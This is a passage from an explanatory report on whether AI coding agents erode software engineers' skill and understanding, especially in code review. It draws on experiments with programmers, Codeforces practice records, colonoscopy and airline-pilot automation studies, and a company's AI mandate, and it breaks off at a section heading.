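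Whether AI caused the decline is less clear. Adopters were larger than other firms and more concentrated in technology and professional services, where companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Hosseini and Lichtinger controlled for industry trends and found no evidence that adopters' junior employment had been more sensitive to earlier interest-rate shocks. But the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. The researchers suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to replace junior work soon, in which case hiring could recover if those expectations prove wrong.

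The study also covers every occupation, and its data end just before Shopify and other firms announced their mandates. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that cutting junior roles will leave software with fewer maintainers and architects, but acknowledges that the labour-market findings it relies on do not isolate junior software jobs. A Danish study cited in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that early-career employment declined, but that firms that adopted AI mainly reorganised tasks instead of cutting staff.

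Managers' stated preferences suggest that some junior jobs are safer from AI than others. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers rated how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. They were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale when the tasks required judgment and independent problem-solving than when the tasks were standardised.

 

Even a real drop in junior hiring might not last. In Friebel and colleagues' model, firms that become more productive through AI freeze junior hiring, run short of seniors some years later, and then hire juniors in large numbers again. The juniors who looked for work during the freeze become a "lost cohort" with fewer chances to learn. If AI instead mainly helps juniors learn faster, firms permanently need fewer of them for each senior, so hiring fewer juniors would not by itself mean a shortage of skilled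 reviewers.

### Whether reviewing is practice enough

Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample believe that reviewing agents' pull requests makes them better at spotting subtle bugs. The causal model includes this effect, which could make up for the practice engineers lose by writing less code.

How much an engineer learns from reviewing code probably depends on feedback. When she writes code, she can learn from a failing test within minutes that she has misunderstood something, but if she approves a faulty change, she may never hear about it, especially if a colleague or an agent fixes it months later. If Bainbridge was right that people learn to diagnose faults only by finding out whether their ideas worked, reviewing is much better practice in a team that tells reviewers what they missed.

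Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, doubts that checking work can adequately replace producing it, and cites translation as a precedent. As machine translation improved, many translators moved from writing translations to correcting machine drafts. Clients paid less for this, although correcting text that is fluent but wrong can take more care than translating from scratch. Rajpal argues that workers who only correct lose their craft through disuse. But the translation evidence Rajpal cites covers pay and job content, and doesn't measure whether translators became worse at translating or at spotting errors. Rajpal also writes mainly about freelancers, and notes that engineers on staff have a culture of code review and employer-funded training to help them build judgment.

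Another objection is that engineers are losing skills they will no longer need. If agents write the code, engineers can contribute more by deciding what a system should do and how its parts fit together. An engineer who specifies that the shop must never charge twice for one order, whichever server receives the request, may prevent the fault without reading the fix. Better agents would also make reviewer skill less valuable. If they cut the share of defective changes from 10% to 1%, the hurried team's loss of skill would let through one extra defect about every ten months instead of every month.

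But the engineer can write that specification only if she knows that several servers could cause a problem, and engineers have often learned such things by tracking down faults themselves. Agarwal and colleagues also expect a focus on intent and architecture to increase comprehension debt, even among careful reviewers. One practitioner in their sample said, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." For example, a reviewer who tested the shop's fix on only one server would find that it works.

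## Experiments on what people learn when AI writes the code

If engineers learn by writing and repairing code, people who have AI do that work should know less about it afterwards. Researchers can test this in about an hour by giving two groups the same unfamiliar task and letting only one use AI. The experiments provide far more evidence about skill formation and understanding of particular code than about skill decay, which is too slow to show up in such a short test.

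### Learning a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They randomly gave half of the programmers a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Both groups could use written instructions and web search.

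The participants had 35 minutes to write two short programs. One was a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and had to handle missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without using AI. It tested whether they could find errors in code, work out what code did and explain the library's main concepts.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. Anthropic is the AI company that employs Tamkin and ran the fellowship programme under which Shen did the work. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). Anthropic describes the AI group's score as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the score was about a quarter lower. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.

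People with AI finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But everyone with AI completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant without AI hit three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and many of the extra errors involved the Trio concepts that the quiz covered. Both groups had read plenty of code. If this explanation is right, reading agents' code may keep engineers good at reading it without teaching them how it fails, and reviewers need both. But the researchers had not planned to compare question types, and each type had only a few questions.

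Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced programmers also seem to learn less about an unfamiliar library when they have AI help. This does not show that they lost anything they knew before.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

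| Pattern | What the participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
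| Delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table is weak evidence for recommending one pattern over another. A few conceptual questions could have been enough for someone who found Trio easy. People who were lost might have kept asking AI to fix the code, and their difficulty with the material could also explain their low scores. The highest average comes from only two people, so one different participant could have changed it a great deal. Anthropic states that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

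Only 16 of the 25 AI users with a usable recording asked the assistant to generate any code, so the difference in quiz scores is the effect of having an assistant available. People who had to delegate everything might have learned even less.

### How far the result reaches

Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand a whole task to AI, and considers this obvious. He objects mainly to the finding about speed. Many of the AI users retyped the generated code instead of pasting it, and he calculates that, excluding those users, the AI group was 25% faster. Retyping didn't help them on the quiz. He also points out that GPT-4o was already dated and that the participants had little reason to teach themselves Trio.

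Goedecke's more important argument is that engineers who work faster may learn more overall. Suppose an engineer learns 75% as much from each task when she uses AI. She would need to finish a third more tasks to learn as much in total, which seems possible with today's agents. But this works only if the extra tasks teach her what she missed on the earlier ones. If she always delegates debugging, more tasks may teach her about more parts of the system without making her better at tracking down faults. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing really replaces working through a codebase by hand.

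He adds that employers pay engineers to deliver software, so avoiding a much faster tool would make engineers worse at their jobs. He suggests that engineers may eventually need to spend 20% of their time studying their codebases, much as doctors take courses to keep up.

Shen and Tamkin acknowledge other limits. Participants took the quiz right after the task, so it did not measure what they would remember later. They also used a chat assistant, whereas many engineers now use agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less from the user. Later experiments have tested the effects of both a delay before the quiz and the use of an agent.

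### After two days, and with an agent

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports an experiment with 55 computer science undergraduates in Sydney. The students completed three introductory C programming tasks using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, and the web search group scored 69%. The students then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

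The ChatGPT group scored 41% on the first round of questions and 39% on the second. The web-search group scored 53% and 52%. Neither group forgot much over the two days, so the ChatGPT users apparently learned less to begin with. They considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% in the web-search group.

An earlier experiment with beginners learning Python, which Bergh and Vassar cite, found no significant effect of AI on retention, either immediately or a week later. The evidence on beginners is therefore mixed, and results over two days may not hold over a career.

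In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves. The agent group produced more accurate websites in less time, but understood them much less well (d > 0.80).

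This experiment is relevant to whether reviewing is enough practice, because the agent group mainly wrote prompts and approved edits. Many paid little attention to the edits, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all." The seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who sometimes let edits through by sending another prompt. The more careful group had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand, so their care may not explain the whole difference. Even this group understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

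Part of the test measured memory, which matters less in review because a reviewer can see the code. Agent users did worse at recognising which functions and snippets their program contained, and at explaining the purpose of a function they were shown. They did about as well as the chatbot users at predicting how the site would behave if someone changed a particular line. Making such predictions is closer to what a reviewer does, though the researchers suspect these questions may have been too easy.

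The students then had to add features to their own websites without the agent, and both groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that starting with better code helped the agent users but understanding it less held them back. If so, a manager who looked only at how well engineers extended their code could miss the loss of understanding.

### Answering questions about code and finding planted errors

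*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, covered a wider range of people, who could look at their code while answering questions about it. The 69 participants were 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one programming task with AI and one without, and had up to 75 minutes per task. An AI model then wrote questions about each person's code, and the researchers removed the trivial or meaningless ones.

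The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. A statistical model that adjusts for the task and the participant's background gives a smaller drop with AI, of about six percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, with a plausible range of one to 11. Many people answered everything correctly without AI, so harder questions might have revealed a larger gap.

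The loss varied greatly. Undergraduates' median scores were almost the same with and without AI. But when 12 master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch, those with AI averaged 55% on the questions and those without it averaged 93%. AI had also been especially helpful on that task. The groups are small, but the result fits the idea that people understand less when AI does more of the work.

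Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closest to testing review, because they used seeded defects. Their 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then put four or five errors into each piece of code, for example by reversing a condition or changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. They had not told the participants about this test in advance.

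| Code being checked | Errors found | Average time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written by the participant with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The same people checked all three kinds of code, so differences in general skill cannot explain the pattern. It comes mostly from how well they knew the code, which makes this a small-scale example of comprehension debt. False alarms were also more common in unfamiliar code, where 13% of the places participants marked were not errors, compared with 2% to 3% in the code they had produced.

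An engineer who prompts an assistant therefore seems to know the resulting code less well than code she wrote herself, but better than a colleague seeing it for the first time, as reviewers usually are.

The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of writing code by hand. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered how it had looked before, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Memory helps when a researcher has altered working code, but it would not help an engineer who made the mistake herself, because she would remember the faulty version as correct. The planted errors were also local, unlike the online shop's double charge, which only someone who knew that the shop ran on several servers could see.

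### Giving up, and getting answers too easily

Two groups of researchers studied simpler tasks than programming, partly to learn why AI help might reduce people's performance later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% solved and 11% skipped among the others.

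But the comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants in one group meet that threshold. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing people before the AI became available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. AI still reduced later performance, but the evidence that it makes people give up is weaker than the paper's title implies.

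Most adults learned fractions at school, so this experiment comes closer than the Trio study to testing a skill that people already had. It still doesn't show that the skill decayed, because the people without AI had just practised on 11 problems. They may have done better because they had warmed up, not because the AI users had lost ability in a quarter of an hour.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had not used the assistant solved 89%. As in Shen and Tamkin's study, people chose how to use AI, so these gaps may partly reflect prior differences between the groups.

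Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence that choice by varying the penalty for using AI. They asked 124 people to put six objects in order from a set of logical clues. Some had no AI, while the others could ask it to reveal an object's position. A solved puzzle earned one point, and the penalty for asking was either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Everyone did puzzles without AI at the beginning and end.

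By the end, people without AI could correctly place 1.95 more objects per minute than at the start. The improvement was 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. One would expect this order if easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak because the difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). All groups were about equally accurate at the end, though people who had received cheap help took longer per puzzle.

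Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked alone before asking for help. Those who spent more of their time working alone improved more, while the number of times they asked made no clear difference. This could mean that engineers should attempt a problem before turning to an agent, or that people who were learning quickly felt less need for help. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI tutor designed to guide high-school students did less harm than one that wasn't, which gives some causal support to the first interpretation.

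### Studies that found no loss

Some experiments found no clear effect of AI on understanding. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read code with or without AI help and then answered four questions about it. Both groups averaged 3.2 correct answers, which left little room for AI to improve understanding. Reaction times, which the researchers used to measure mental workload, were 11% slower with AI and stayed slower during the quiz, when people no longer had AI help.

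*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot helped people complete tasks in an existing codebase but didn't improve their understanding of it. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 people. According to a summary by Oertel and colleagues, it found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI, though a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

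The questions in these studies were mostly about code that the participants had not written in either condition, which may explain why the results differ from those of the other studies. An engineer who writes code by hand learns how it works as she goes, and she can lose that learning if she uses AI. When she is reading someone else's code, she has less to lose by using AI, but these results give little reason to expect that it will help her understand the code.

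In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other developers to extend. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. Some participants first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to new developers, who extended them without AI. The new developers took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the original developer had used AI.

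This is good evidence against the claim that AI-assisted code is inherently harder to maintain, at least for the tools of late 2024, when the experiment took place. Few developers used autonomous agents then. The researchers measured code quality partly with a metric from CodeScene, the company that employs Borg, but the time developers needed does not depend on that metric. The lack of a statistically significant difference also doesn't prove that the two kinds of code were equally easy to change.

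*Echoes of AI* is compatible with the studies that found a loss of understanding. A developer who takes over a stranger's program has to learn it from the beginning, whether or not the stranger used AI. The experiment did not test whether the original developers understood their own programs less well after using AI, or whether they would have been worse at reviewing later changes. A team could therefore have maintainable code and still build up comprehension debt.

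### Old skills and real reviews

None of these experiments followed engineers who stopped writing code for months. The experiments included experienced people, but tested what they learned about a new library or piece of code. To find out whether senior engineers lose a skill they already had, researchers would need to measure how well they find defects in unfamiliar code, have some rely on agents for a long period while others keep coding by hand, and then measure everyone again. A firm that requires all its engineers to use agents would have to exempt some of them to form a comparison group.

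It is also unclear how well quiz scores predict performance in code review, so a 17-point gap on a quiz cannot yet be converted into a number of missed defects. Shen and Tamkin did not ask anyone to review a pull request, and nobody appears to have checked whether people who score higher on such a quiz catch more defects at work. There is a hint of a link in the study by Oertel and colleagues, where participants who rated their understanding of a piece of code one step higher on a five-point scale took about 20% less time to find each error. But they were checking short programs that they had produced minutes earlier. A reviewer usually checks a larger change that someone else submitted, and may know how the rest of the system works.

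## Skill measured over months and years in programmers, doctors and pilots

A few researchers have followed programmers or doctors for months or years, and others have tested pilots who had spent most of their careers supervising automation.

A study's results are easier to interpret if we know whether its participants already had the skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the skill people already have from the skill they are still forming. The same senior engineer can use existing skill when she repairs a system she knows well and form new skill when she learns an unfamiliar library.

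AI companies have logs of millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers who are applying what they already know. The logs record tasks and output, but not whether anyone could later do the work alone. Experiments do measure this, but with about a thousand people at most, usually students or novices. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population. Similarly, a software firm can't tell from its count of merged pull requests whether its junior engineers are learning from the agents' work or just passing it on.

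Fan's review includes two large datasets that measure ability, both from platforms that test or rank their users. After ChatGPT came out, students on a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. The other dataset comes from Codeforces, where programmers solve practice puzzles and compete in timed contests.

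### Practice records from Codeforces

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) follows 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025, a period that includes the launches of GitHub Copilot in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2022. Each user's rating rises or falls with contest results, as in chess, so it grows only if she gains on other competitors.

Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for traces of it in how people practised. Someone working without AI often submits a solution, sees it fail, and tries again a few minutes later. Someone who submits AI-generated code should succeed more often on the first attempt and need fewer attempts per problem. They should also make fewer quick retries, partly because it is hard to fix code they didn't write. Yao combined these three measures into a single score, the "AI-prompt signature".

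Among 5,283 users with no known link to elite contests, those with a stronger signature after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. A signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. This difference was nearly twice as large among people who had started competing after Copilot's launch, and close to zero among those who had started before 2019.

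Another 1,407 users had competed in the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which is for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both contests select finalists through qualifying rounds and hold supervised finals without AI. In this group, Yao found no clear relationship between the signature and rating growth, and some seemed to benefit. Among the 67 university contestants who had started after Copilot's launch, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems.

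Yao thinks selection could explain this difference, so it may not mean that talented programmers can use AI without harm. Some people let AI do their practice for them, while others practise just as hard and use AI to learn more from it. Their practice records may look alike, but the first group would struggle in a qualifying round without AI, so few of them would reach the elite contests. Yao cannot tell from the data whether the contests only filter out such people or whether the prospect of competing persuades more people to practise properly.

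The evidence is also weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Practice had begun to shift towards the signature before the AI tools came out, and the shift was largest on problems that AI handles badly, so something other than AI may have contributed. The result for elite competitors also depends on which users were counted. Yao excluded users who had not practised regularly after ChatGPT's release, which removed 43% of the elite group and 34% of the others. When Yao relaxed this requirement, a stronger signature was associated with slower growth among elite competitors as well. Because Codeforces cannot enforce its ban on AI during contests, the ratings may partly measure skill at using AI. Fan describes the finding as a difference between people who substitute AI for practice and people who combine the two, but Yao did not observe either habit directly.

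For code review, the study is mainly relevant to how junior engineers acquire skill. Yao found that skill grew more slowly, which is not evidence that experienced programmers lose it. Contest problems are also short and precisely stated, whereas a reviewer often has to work out what a change is supposed to do and how it affects a large system. But quick retries, which became rarer, are a form of debugging practice, and Shen and Tamkin suspected that their participants scored lower on the quiz because they had less such practice.

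The selection argument applies more directly to firms. A firm that judges engineers only by what they produce with agents has no equivalent of the qualifying round, so engineers who skipped the practice could become reviewers alongside those who did it. An AI mandate might also have a larger effect than the one Yao measured, because Codeforces users chose how much to use AI, while a quota applies even to engineers who would rather practise by hand.

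### Colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI, which marked possible growths on the screen, switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept performing some colonoscopies without it.

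The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

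But the centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, freeing the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The patients could therefore have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and the doctors may have been more hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether haste explained the decline. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, which might have shown whether detection rates fell everywhere that winter.

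Other results are also reasons for caution. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those centres happened to have had an unusually good three months. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers, though the numbers were small.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. In a code reviewer, that would be a loss of attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

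In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors had reallocated their skill. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and can concentrate on other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

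### Later studies that found no decline

A larger study in Japan found no such loss. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed the 4,712 colonoscopies in the analysis. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the centre installed AI kept improving in the rooms without it, and the weaker doctors showed no significant change.

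Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide some harm from AI. The researchers also did not assign patients to rooms at random. Critics pointed out that doctors found invasive cancers in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients and acknowledges that it is hard to separate the direct effects of AI from what doctors learned by using it.

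Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after they lose access to AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

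| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but the researchers found no clear lasting benefit after adjusting for differences between patients.

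This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss among the experienced doctors. The results are consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. Because the researchers counted only larger growths, they would have missed any decline in finding small ones.

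Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once they stop using it. But the doctors in Okumura's study also alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection rates did not fall. The studies used different AI systems and different measures, and none randomly assigned doctors to use AI. The Polish decline is a warning, but later research has not yet confirmed it.

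An endoscopist has to notice a growth in a moving picture, whereas a code reviewer can reread a change. The AI in the colonoscopy studies was also more like an AI reviewer than a coding agent, because the doctors still performed every examination themselves and the AI pointed out places to look at more closely. If the Polish result is real, engineers who get used to an AI reviewer may search less thoroughly without one. The studies provide much less evidence about engineers who stop writing code, because none of these doctors stopped doing colonoscopies.

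### What pilots could still do without automation

Airline pilots are a closer match for engineers who use agents, because the automation flies most of the route while the pilots supervise. Bainbridge expected people in this position to lose their manual skill and their ability to diagnose faults.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, 73% of them in planes with a computer that manages navigation. Only two said they ever practised without either the autopilot or the display that tells them how to steer. The pilots were a little rusty, but they could still read their instruments and control the plane, and they made few serious errors.

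The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. The researchers took away the navigation computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons. All but one tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate it. But many lost track of where the plane was or what they had to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if she cannot see the runway, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

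The researchers also switched off the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| One heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed each problem, but they often failed to handle it well. Another altimeter in the cockpit was correct, but five pilots never visibly checked it, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and eight of them triggered it at least four times.

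The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they could not tell whether automation had worn these skills away. They had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. Pilots who said they sometimes practised this in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

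Attention may also have affected the pilots' performance. Every couple of minutes, except during the faults, a researcher asked them whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have stopped following the computer's work on ordinary flights and lost their skill through lack of practice. But easily distracted pilots might have done badly in the simulator even if they had lost no skill.

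An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, gives stronger evidence that such skills decay. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported on pilots they had trained to a good standard, kept from flying for four months, and then tested again. The pilots could still control the plane well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. An engineer who uses agents still reads code every day, so her skills would probably fade more slowly than those of someone who stops altogether.

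Pilots' manual control can also suffer. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to land by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, followed the landing path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen reports that 30 airline pilots fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate when they flew basic manoeuvres without automation. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Pilots could become less precise without crossing those limits.

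Code review mostly requires the kind of thinking that the 747 pilots found difficult. A slow diagnosis does less harm in code review than in a plane that is about to stall, and a reviewer can compare the code with its tests, much as a pilot can compare two altimeters.

But she has to make that comparison, and nearly a third of the pilots showed no sign of making it, even though the correct reading was within view. Tests are also less useful if they share a weakness with the code. The pilots' airspeed indicators all failed together because they depended on the same blocked system, so comparing them could not reveal the true speed. Likewise, neither the agent's fix for the online shop nor its tests allow for several servers.

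### Accountants, lawyers and the missing study of engineers

Evidence from office work is thinner, though the conditions are more like those of code review. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Like code reviewers, they worked at desks and remained accountable for the results. However, this finding does not establish that they had become worse at spotting errors in finished accounts.

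Yao cites a more encouraging result from a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. When the lawyers later worked without AI, seniors who had used it did better than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used it did no better on average, though more of them scored either well or poorly. Experienced people may therefore learn from good AI output, at least over a few months in which they still do much of the work. In a call-centre study that Yao also cites, staff who had used an AI assistant remained faster than before they had it, even during outages.

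No published study appears to have measured how well experienced engineers review code without AI and then tested them again after months or years of working with agents. Fan identifies a similar gap for general-purpose AI assistants, as none of the studies in Fan's review linked large numbers of people's usage records to their own later performance without AI. Fan proposes that researchers, with users' consent, combine such records with independent tests and vary whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

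For many engineers, it is already too late to measure what they could do before they used agents. Researchers could instead ask engineers who differ in how much code they have recently written by hand to find the same seeded defects, as Haslbeck and Hoermann compared long-haul and short-haul pilots. The main difficulty would be selection, because engineers who still write code by hand may be more skilled or enjoy debugging more. A firm that bars agents from some systems for security reasons would offer a fairer comparison, provided it had not put its best engineers on those systems.

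## Records of code review under a company mandate and on public projects

Code-hosting platforms keep a record of every review, including who approved the pull request, when, and what comments they left. Researchers have used these records to follow one company through an AI mandate and to compare how people on public projects review changes from agents and from colleagues.

### A target of twice as many pull requests

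The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for AI coding tools without limiting tokens or the number of users, so the researchers treat it as close to the best case for a mandate, not as a typical firm.

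The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and include logs of who used the AI tools. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

The early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing AI users with non-users would not show how much of this came from AI. The researchers therefore compared the change in each developer's output after she started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 when she starts using AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the researchers would attribute about four of her six extra pull requests to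 AI, because whatever raised the colleagues' output probably affected her too. Developers started in different months, so the researchers could make this comparison at many dates.

Once the researchers accounted for each person's AI use, output was only about 10% higher after the mandate than before. In their preferred analysis, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI, and the gain grew with use, reaching 46% at the April 2026 level of use. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller average effects that were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Productive developers also use AI more because they have more work to do with it, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

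The mandate may still have led developers to start using AI tools. Most first used Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, in the wave of adoption that followed the email. But 113 of the 564 developers with enough data never appear in the tool logs, although 36 of those 113 submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-authored.

Pull requests also grew larger, so engineers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request went from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests. Reviewers therefore had many more changes to read, and those changes were typically longer.

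### How the company's reviewers kept up

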